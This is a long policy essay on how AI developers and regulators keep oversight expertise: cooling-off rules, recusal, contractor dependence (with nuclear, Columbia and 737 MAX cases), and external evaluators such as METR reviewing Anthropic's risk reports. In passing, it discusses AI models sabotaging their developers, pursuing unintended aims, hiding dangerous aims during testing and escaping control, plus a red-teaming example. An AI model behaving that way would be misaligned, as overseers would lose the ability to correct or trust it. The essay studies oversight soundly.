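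The Code of Federal Regulations' *One-Year Restriction on Post-Employment Activities of Senior Examiners* (2005) sets out the FDIC's version of this restriction. It applies to an examiner who has continuing, broad and lead responsibility for a bank, routinely deals with its staff, and spends a substantial part of her time on it. If she held that role for at least two of her last 12 months at the FDIC, she may not accept pay from the bank or its parent company for a year after leaving, including as a director or consultant. An examiner who breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $250,000, a ban from the industry of up to five years, or both. The FDIC's chair can waive the restriction in writing if doing so would not harm the integrity of supervision.

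The rule is narrow, because an examiner can join any other bank the day after she resigns, and can join the same bank if she gave up the lead role 11 months before resigning. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended its own version to deputies, team leaders and some other senior staff (Federal Reserve, 2016), which raised the number of examiners covered from about 100 to about 250, according to Funds Society. The central bank's inspector general, the Federal Reserve OIG, later looked at four of the regional Reserve Banks and found that they decided differently who counted as a senior examiner.

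This rule would be hard to copy for AI. An institute's biology specialist may test every lab's models without leading the work on any of them, so the bank rule would not cover her. If the institute instead barred her from every lab whose models she had tested, she could not work for any major developer for a year. The rule would suit an official who manages the relationship with a single lab much better, and favouritism would also be easiest in that job.

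### What a waiting period costs

The objection that rules that delay moves to industry drive away good staff dates back to at least 1934. That year, Senator James Couzens proposed barring federal bank examiners from working for banks for two years after they left. An examiner told the Senate that a man in his job had nothing to look forward to unless he could go into a bank, and Couzens eventually dropped the idea.

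Kalmenovitz and colleagues tried to measure this downside with a model based on their federal data. The table shows the estimated effects of changing the existing one-year limit on contact.

| Change | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the limit | Up 1.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| Keep it, but double the chance of catching lenient officials | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

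Better detection would deter more recruits in total than a longer limit, but it would reduce leniency by about 12% for every 1% of staff the agency loses, compared with about 4% for the longer limit. The longer limit does little partly because employees can avoid it by keeping their pay below the threshold. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that congressional staff respond to a similar rule in the same way.

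Avoiding the limit also harms continuity. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that employees who clustered below the limit had earned more promotions and bonuses than their peers, but accepted fewer promotions as they approached it. A rule meant to protect an agency's independence can therefore discourage some of its best people from taking senior posts.

These estimates are averages for the whole federal government, and the losses would probably be greater at an AI institute. Its researchers can earn several times as much at a lab, and their skills go out of date quickly, so a year away from advanced models would hurt their careers more than it would a bank examiner's. But their knowledge of a lab's unreleased models also goes out of date within the year, so even a short wait would protect much of that lab's confidential information from a competitor.

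Kempf's results suggest that a broad ban could also make ratings worse. If the hope of a job at a bank makes analysts more accurate, a ban would weaken that incentive. She argues that a ban limited to firms the analyst has recently rated would do less damage. Detecting biased judgements could also take little effort. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, US credit rating agencies have had to disclose when an analyst joins a company she helped to rate, and to review her earlier work. An AI institute could likewise ask a second tester to recheck some of a leaver's recent judgements about her new employer. Staff would know about the check in advance, and nobody would have to wait before taking a new job.

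### Recusal and shareholdings

Recusal means taking no part in decisions that involve a personal conflict of interest. Unlike a cooling-off period, it can also apply to people who have just arrived from industry. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2015 would have required financial regulators to recuse themselves for two years from decisions that substantially benefited a former employer or client, according to a Chicago Booth article. The bill had not left committee when the article appeared.

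How much recusal weakens oversight depends on how many other people can do the work. Suppose an institute has 12 testers, three from each of four labs. If they all recuse themselves from testing their former employers' models, nine testers remain for each lab, which is manageable. But if only one of the 12 can run a difficult biology test, the institute can't run it on her former lab's models, just as if she had resigned.

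Christiano's case shows how broad recusal may have to be. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is still a senior technical adviser at CAISI but will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations is sensible because a director of one lab also has an interest in how its competitors' models are judged. But evaluating models is the centre's main work and one of Christiano's main skills. His recusal protects the centre's independence but deprives it of much of his help, while OpenAI gains a director who understands how the government tests models.

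Shares create a similar problem for people who have left a lab for good. A former employee may still own a large stake in the company, and she would profit if it launched on time or if a competitor had to wait. Disclosing the stake allows a manager to assign the work to someone else or ask her to sell, and it lets readers of her findings take the stake into account, but it does not remove her interest. Selling can be difficult while a company is private. A useful disclosure would also cover any conditions on the shares, since until 2024 OpenAI staff could lose theirs by criticising the company after they left.

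The clearest documented recusal at an AI body is Christiano's at CAISI. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so its employees are also subject to the general federal limits on lobbying former colleagues, but these do not stop a tester from joining a lab whose models she has just evaluated. Staff at the UK institute are subject to the general conduct rules for British civil servants, and staff at the EU AI Office to those for European Commission staff. Private evaluators have to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's three conditions cover ownership, other business and payment between an evaluator and an AI company. An evaluator could therefore meet all three while one of its testers held shares in the lab she was testing or was applying for a job there.

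## Safety work done by contractors and what the client stops knowing

An organisation can stop understanding its own safety work without losing any staff. When an AI developer pays an outside firm to test or monitor a model, the people who learn most from the work are employed by that firm, and they move on when the contract ends. The nuclear and aerospace industries have relied on contractors for much longer, and their regulators and accident investigators have thought carefully about what a client needs to keep.

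### How a client loses the ability to judge

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model will help people write convincing scam messages. It hires a firm to make 1,000 attempts to get such help. Over six weeks, the firm's testers learn that certain wordings nearly work and that the model complies more readily in Portuguese. They don't have enough time to try long conversations. The firm then delivers the spreadsheet the contract requires, which shows that the model refused 97% of the time but leaves out these other details.

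The figure is accurate, but it leaves out most of what the testers learned. The developer did not ask for near-misses or doubts, and the firm had no reason to spend unpaid hours writing them up. When the contract ends, the testers start work for other clients.

For its next model, the developer hires a cheaper firm, which reports a refusal rate of 99%. The safeguards may have improved, or the new testers may be worse at writing attacks. Someone who had worked closely with the first team could check by trying the wordings that nearly succeeded last time. Without such a person, the developer has to accept the figure without checking it. It will also write a worse specification for the third round, because it never learned that long conversations were a gap.

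When an employee leaves, her colleagues have usually picked up some of what she knew by working beside her. When a contracting firm does the work, the colleagues who pick up this knowledge work for the firm rather than the client.

The developer could learn more by having both firms test the same model before the first contract ends. Suppose the first firm finds 30 weaknesses, the second finds 20, and 10 of these are the same. The second firm has found a third of the weaknesses the first firm found. If it has also found about a third of all weaknesses, there are about 60 in total, and neither firm has found about 20 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both firms will tend to find the easy ones. But the comparison requires someone at the developer who can tell whether two differently worded attacks exploit the same weakness.

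### The intelligent customer

An intelligent customer is an organisation that keeps enough in-house expertise to specify, check and, if necessary, reject its contractors' work. The idea is central to UK nuclear regulation. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, sets out what a company licensed to run a nuclear site must be able to do. The company stays responsible for safety whoever does the work, so it must know when it needs outside work, set the standards, supervise the contractor and judge the result.

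The company has to keep what ONR calls a core safety capability, meaning enough competent people to control safety at all times, including technical, operational and managerial staff who understand the site's safety case. Some of them must be able to oversee each kind of contracted work that could affect nuclear safety. Others form the "design authority", which has to understand the plant well enough to keep its design sound throughout the plant's life.

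If a contractor prepares a company's safety case, ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, accepts that the company's staff may be unable to repeat the detailed analysis. But they must be able to tell whether the contractor used a suitable method and the right data, challenge its assumptions, and lead the presentation of the argument to ONR. The last requirement is a useful test for any industry, because a company that can't answer questions about its own safety without its contractor's help has probably handed over too much.

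ONR also expects the company to plan for turnover by listing the posts that matter for safety, working out where it depends on a single person or a specialised contractor, and preparing for losing them. Anyone who oversees a contractor must formally hand that responsibility to a successor when changing jobs. ONR prefers direct employees for the core capability but allows secondees and "embedded" contractors, who follow the company's own training and procedures. Secondees must not be able to return to their parent company, alone or as a group, unless the company has arranged for continuity.

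A reactor's designer never counts towards the core capability, no matter how long it stays involved. A company building a new plant has to show how it will take over the designer's knowledge as the work proceeds.

ONR bases these expectations partly on past failures. It says that decisions about contractors directly contributed to events including the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and on Deepwater Horizon in 2010. That is a good reason to take the principle seriously, but the guide doesn't measure how much safer intelligent customers are than other companies.

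An AI developer could apply the same principle without employing a specialist in every dangerous subject. It could hire virologists to test a model, as long as someone on its own staff could tell whether the virologists had asked the right questions. Tomek Korbak had a similar role as OpenAI's technical contact for METR, although METR was investigating the company rather than working as an ordinary supplier.

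### NASA and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank after lift-off and breached the shuttle's heat protection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the accident partly to the policy environment in which NASA had worked since the end of the Cold War. The board wrote that it gave organisational causes as much weight as the physical one.

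The board's summary did not list reliance on contractors among the main organisational causes of the Columbia accident. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, those causes included years of limited resources, schedule pressure, shifting priorities and a mistaken belief that the shuttle was operational rather than still in development.

The mistaken belief that the shuttle was mature led NASA to turn over much of its operation to a single contractor, along with many of NASA's own responsibilities for safety, according to John Logsdon, a member of the board. A union of NASA engineers quoted him in a statement that SpaceNews published. The union had an interest in doing so because it wanted more technical work to stay in-house, but his reasoning is sound. If a vehicle is predictable, a client can supervise by checking that the contractor follows procedures,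 but a vehicle still in development keeps producing odd results, and the client needs its own engineers to judge what they mean.

NASA had always used contractors, and from its founding in 1958 until the Challenger accident in 1986, its engineers worked closely with them on safety. According to Logsdon, NASA then handed much of the checking to contractors as well. Hal Gehman, who chaired the board that investigated the 2003 Columbia accident, described the organisational cause as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", as reported by Warwick, who covered the inquiry for FlightGlobal. The board recommended that NASA set up an independent engineering authority. It had no confidence that extra vigilance after the accident would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

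Outsourcing therefore seems to have contributed to a broader failure. Some of the missing knowledge may not have existed anywhere. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Findings* state that NASA did not fully understand why foam came off on almost every flight, and that there was no approved way to examine the installed foam without damaging it. More in-house engineers might have pressed harder for an explanation, but they could not simply have asked a contractor for one.

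### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it lets employees of manufacturers such as Boeing carry out many of the checks on its behalf. Unlike ordinary contractors, these people work for the company whose aircraft they are checking. The FAA still has the same problem as any client, since it must judge work it did not do.

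Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

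The FAA initially delegated approval of about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing, and delegated more as the work went on, including safety documents on MCAS that it had originally kept. Boeing spread its description of MCAS across several documents and did not update some of them when it expanded what the system could do. Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. Some of the staff assigned were new engineers with little relevant experience.

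According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing's managers approved a redesign in March 2016 that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surfaces at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

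Some of the missing information was known to the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay he considered catastrophic. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The rules did not require Boeing to share the result. Boeing also did not share a concern about what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly.

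Boeing's procedures discouraged representatives from contacting the FAA directly. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, representatives with a problem first had to try to solve it within Boeing's certification organisation. They could contact FAA engineers only to understand a documented method better, and had to submit a summary of the conversation afterwards. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

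The House report gave delegation more weight than the technical review did and was harsher about it. One of the review's 12 main recommendations concerned delegation, and the reviewers thought that extensive delegation was safe if the FAA was involved enough. They believed that such involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight. Two of its five main themes were the representatives' conflict of interest and Boeing's influence over the FAA. The other three were production pressure, faulty technical assumptions and Boeing's concealment of information.

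A separate expert committee set up by the US transportation secretary opposed dismantling the system. According to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*, the committee warned that radical changes could undermine the collaboration and expertise behind aviation's safety record. This is compatible with the technical review, because a regulator can delegate a great deal of work if it keeps enough experts to notice what needs a closer look.

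Hiring more experts would not have solved the whole problem. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, and the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had ignored warnings from its specialist engineers.

### Who does contract safety work for AI companies

AI companies use contractors for four main kinds of safety work. The table shows why a client can receive everything it ordered and still miss much of what the workers learned.

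| Workers | What the client receives | What may stay with the workers |
|---|---|---|
| Data raters | Scores and corrected answers for training | Which instructions were unclear and which scores were guesses |
| Content moderators | Decisions on posts or conversations | New slang, new kinds of abuse and cases that no rule fits |
| Contract red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful outputs | A list of successful attacks | Attacks that nearly worked and ideas they had no time to try |
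| Compliance consultants, who help a company meet its legal duties | Policies, risk assessments and regulatory filings | Weak evidence and doubtful readings of the law |

Raters are the largest group of contractors whose numbers are public. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. On one, Project Lily, hundreds of people read real ChatGPT conversations and check, among other things, whether the model flatters users or presents itself as too human. Mercor, which supplies such workers, has about 30,000 professionals active each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). There seem to be no comparable figures for contract red-teamers or compliance consultants.

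### How these contracts ended in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Telus, a Canadian company, cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona, where its staff had moderated content for Meta. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that Telus attributed the cuts to the end of its contract with Meta and that the main unions agreed to the terms. A smaller union has asked a court to cancel the redundancies. It calls them retaliation, because more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay that they said depended on their language and origin. Either way, Meta lost the services of some 2,000 moderators, and none of those losses counted as turnover among its own employees.

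Some projects end much faster. 凤凰网 describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging answers. The project paused two days after she started, and several days later a supervisor told everyone it was over. If Katya had found a flaw in the criteria, she would have had almost no time to report it. Mercor soon offered her a different job, judging chatbot conversations that seemed to involve people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English.

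A supplier can also go out of business. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported in November that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Meta and OpenAI had already stopped using Sama, so their current work may not suffer, but they would soon be unable to ask it how its workers had interpreted an old instruction.

Meta has also been replacing human reviewers with software. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the work in June. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report in which an employee said that some teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes another employee who repeatedly tried to contact certain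 teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people. Even if that is right, an employee with an unusual problem still needs to find someone who understands it.

### Why warnings do not reach the client

A contractor who notices something worrying may not know whom to tell. Katya's managers referred only to "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or why. Most of the workers in the same article asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. The contractors who spoke to Cox were not allowed to talk to the press.

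Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because raters may see users' private conversations and a developer doesn't want competitors to learn its training methods. But terms meant to stop leaks can make workers afraid to raise a problem with anyone outside their immediate team, including the client the terms protect.

Subcontracting also makes it harder for warnings to reach the client. A rater's warning might go to a reviewer, a project manager, the supplier's account manager, the developer's purchasing staff and then a safety researcher. If four out of five warnings get through each of these five steps, about a third reach the researcher (0.8⁵). The losses are unlikely to be random, because a supplier that hopes for more work has little reason to report that its own instructions were confusing or its last batch of ratings was poor.

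Workers also have reasons to keep quiet. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on accounts from US data workers, lists complaints of time pressure, inadequate training, unclear performance measures and sudden loss of access to work. A worker who doesn't know how her supplier judges her may guess at an ambiguous case rather than ask about it.

Information can also fail to reach contractors. On OpenAI's projects, reviewers check other contractors' work for signs that it was produced with AI, which Mercor's contracts forbid. One document tells them not to explain their suspicions, because doing so would help cheats avoid detection. That makes sense as security, but a careful rater who is suspected by mistake can't learn what went wrong.

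A developer could avoid much of this by naming an employee whom any contractor may contact about a safety problem without going through the supplier. The contract would have to state that this contact does not breach confidentiality.

### Which tasks a developer can hand over

Contractors can rate thousands of conversations a day in many languages, which few developers could manage with their own staff. A developer can also hire a specialist for a month when it doesn't need her all year. Contractors can start quickly, too. Mercor offered Katya her second job on a Sunday evening, with a training session 45 minutes later. The data workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity report valued flexible work. Aviation authorities around the world also delegate work to get access to more experts than they could employ.

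The risk is lowest where the client can easily check the result. One contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. A developer can catch this by mixing in comparisons whose right answers it already knows. Suppose each rater unknowingly judges 20 such pairs and must get at least 15 right. Someone choosing at random has about a 2% chance of passing, while someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 99% chance. This works well for clear-cut questions, as long as the developer's own staff can write good test pairs, but poorly where experts disagree about the right answer.

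When a developer outsources red-teaming, it can check any successful attack the contractor reports by running it again. If the contractor finds nothing, the developer may be unable to judge the result, because it depends on how skilled the testers were and what they tried. A company can therefore use almost any contractor to find weaknesses, but it should be much more careful about relying on a contractor's conclusion that there are none.

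Tests that need rare expertise fall in between. A developer can hire outside specialists for them if at least one employee works alongside the specialists, reads their raw results and hears about their doubts. Two employees would be better, because ONR treats dependence on one person as a weakness that needs a backup plan.

Some work should stay in-house even if a contractor could do it well. This includes choosing which dangers to test for, setting risk thresholds, interpreting ambiguous results, deciding whether safeguards are good enough and following up unresolved concerns. In each case, the developer will later need to know the reasons for the decision, and the person who made it has to be there to defend or change it. A compliance consultant can draft a report to a regulator, for example, but an employee should decide which claims to make and be able to answer the regulator's questions.

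## Outside auditors and evaluators: independence against familiarity

A developer that keeps these decisions in-house still needs outsiders to check them. Outside auditors face the same trade-off as a company's own reviewers. A newcomer brings a fresh view but may accept a poor answer because she has nothing to compare it with. A long-serving auditor can recognise a poor answer but may have become lenient.

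Being paid by the lab can make an outside auditor or evaluator more lenient. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from a lab and expects to keep the work for ten years if the lab is happy. In the first year, a harsh report puts $9 million of future income at risk. With one non-renewable three-year term, the firm risks at most $2 million in the first year and nothing in the last, but it has to leave just as it has come to understand the lab.

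### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors are paid comes from Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where plants likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Many audits were priced below the cost of taking the pollution readings, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

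The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed half of the plants in each region under a new scheme, which assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the agency's.

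Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new scheme reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Plants under the scheme also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so honest reports put those plants at the greatest risk.

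Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old arrangement was a bigger problem than the auditors' character.

Gujarat already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Neither rule had stopped the false reports. A time limit does little if the client still chooses the next auditor and sets the price.

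Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered, although other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped. A second team could also measure the same chimney and find the first team's mistake, an advantage that AI auditors often lack. A second evaluator can rerun a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but no repeat measurement can check a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low.

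### Auditors who come back

Familiarity can weaken an audit regardless of who pays for it. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before and when the factory paid for the audit. Better-trained teams reported more. Factories may fix problems between visits, so a drop in violations doesn't always mean the auditor was lenient. But if a returning auditor reports fewer violations than a new one would at the same factory, the client has a reason to request the same auditor again.

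Financial regulators have tried to limit familiarity by requiring auditors to rotate. US rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. EU rules generally require listed companies to change the firm itself after ten years, with some extensions. The United States considered a similar requirement in 2002 but did not adopt it, even though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour, according to Duflo and colleagues.

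Most of the evidence suggests that changing audit firms lowers audit quality at first. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found that US companies' financial reports were of lower quality in an audit firm's second and third years than in its fourth to eighth. They found no decline after nine years or more. However, companies in trouble may be more likely to change auditors, which would make new auditors look worse than they are. Cameran and colleagues (2015) largely avoided this problem by studying Italy, where the law forced companies to change firms on a schedule. They also found lower quality in the first three years after a change.

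Changing the individual auditor while keeping the firm looks more promising. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied compulsory changes of audit partner in China. Auditors required more corrections to companies' draft accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first year. The new partner probably saw things the departing partner had missed, and the departing partner had good reason to be careful, knowing that someone would soon look through her work.

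AI evaluators may need less than three years to learn a lab's systems, and much of what they learn goes out of date sooner than knowledge of a company's accounts. If they did need three years, a three-year limit would remove each evaluator just as she began to do her best work.

### How labs choose and admit evaluators

External evaluators are supposed to judge AI developers, unlike contract testers, who supply developers with results. But evaluators need a developer's permission to get access, and developers choose most of their external evaluators and decide what to show them.

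In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun this work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved in and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), which also reports that they have company equipment and desks.

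Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should not own shares in the company or depend on it. METR, a nonprofit that seeks donations, comes close to meeting the financial requirement. METR's *Updates* report that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Accenture is a commercial firm, so its independence depends more on its fee and on any other business it does with Anthropic.

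Most placements have been short. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and another spent three weeks at OpenAI later that year with someone from Redwood Research. Apollo Research planned for its team to spend four months at OpenAI. Anthropic describes its new arrangement with METR as ongoing, but does not appear to have announced a minimum term or said whether the same six people will stay.

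METR has also tried assessing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and METR planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In a progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than reviews of a single model at its release. Periodic assessments also help with continuity, since an evaluator who returns on a schedule can ask what happened to last year's concerns even if no new model is due.

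### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's repeated reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments show what a returning evaluator can and can't do. In the table, "sabotage" means a model deliberately undermining the company's work, and "misalignment" means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

| Published | Subject | What METR could use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage (pilot report) | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, written answers and interviews with key staff |
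| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | A version with five passages missing from the public one, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | AI that automates research | Unpublished material, including some from an earlier review |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's internal risk report only |
| November 2026 | AI that automates research | A private risk report and extensive internal data |

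The May review shows the value of using a returning auditor. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but thought the company's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, which a newly hired auditor would not have had.

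The October review came from a more limited arrangement that predated the embedded team. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have cut parts of the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

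Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

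Part of METR's judgement depended on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could therefore view the monitoring more favourably than METR did, and would have to take METR's word for the difference. A new evaluator would have the same problem if Anthropic gave them only the public files.

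In November METR had much deeper access, but readers could see less of the evidence for its conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted evidence.

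It makes sense that redactions increased, because an evaluator who sees more of a company sees more of its secrets. The company's caution is also reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But heavy redaction makes an assessment depend more on the people who wrote it. If they leave METR, no one else will be able to reconstruct their reasoning from the public record.

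Repeated work does not seem to have made METR uncritical. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. But METR agreed in its May, October and November reviews that the overall risk was low. Criticising the evidence for a conclusion is easier than telling a company that the conclusion is wrong and its launch should stop, and these reviews don't show how METR or Anthropic would behave in that case.

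Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR could not meaningfully check the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some lab employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a government, and the bank can't remove them.

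The objection about authority is the more serious one. METR runs on donations, so it doesn't need a lab's fee, but it still needs a lab's permission to do this work, and a funder may find an evaluator less useful if labs shut it out. Social ties are harder to assess. METR could keep people with close personal ties out of a particular review, but the field is so small that a rule against all friendships would exclude many of the people who understand the work.

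The weakness of the science makes this harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of "auditing" implied more than anyone could verify, because companies do not make standard claims about safety and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Two competent evaluators could therefore read the same evidence differently. When a lab changes evaluators, nobody may be able to tell whether a higher risk estimate reflects a more dangerous model or a more cautious evaluator. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

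### The deadline of 31 December

More companies will soon face these choices. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration's AI task force and the six companies that had signed the White House accord agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which cover four of its main goals.

Under an accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal team by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, and to hire an external auditor by the same date to do the same. The accord sets no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan reports that the companies also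 set a January date for board reviews.

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards for controls are due, so they may sign contracts before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. Four weeks is also very little time to find a good auditor. Anthropic could name an evaluator it already uses, but Nvidia and SpaceX were not part of METR's four-company pilot and may have much more work to do.

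The published timetable does not seem to specify how long an auditor must serve, whether the company must ever change auditors, who pays, or whether the auditor reports to the public, the government or only the board. Unless the task force adds rules on these points, each company will probably choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, and could replace one that reported bad news. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, which would be an opportunity to settle these questions.

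### External evaluation under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about when a company needs outside evaluators. Its safety chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

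However, the code lets the company choose its evaluator and does not set a rotation schedule or a central source of payment. Its exception for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is understandable while so few evaluators exist, but it gives companies less reason to help the market grow.

Seth and Sankarapu judged that outside evaluators could only partly check compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers the most capable models, and only if developers gave them secure access beyond ordinary testing. They judged California's law more harshly, because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require access that evaluators did not have. One reason is that a model that hides a dangerous aim during testing can behave exactly like one without such an aim.

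They based these judgements on access agreements from 2024 and 2025, and METR's access to Anthropic now goes further. Evaluators who can follow a model through training have more evidence than its test answers alone would give them. But they need months inside one company to understand what they find, so the best method for detecting hidden aims also makes evaluators most familiar with the people they are judging.

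### Rotating people, changing firms or assigning auditors centrally

A lab or regulator can limit familiarity without starting again from nothing each time. The main designs protect different things.

| Design | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the firm and rotate its staff | The firm's files, methods and access | The firm still wants to keep the client |
| Change the firm, with a period of joint work | Some of the old firm's knowledge, plus a second opinion | The lab needs two qualified firms at once |
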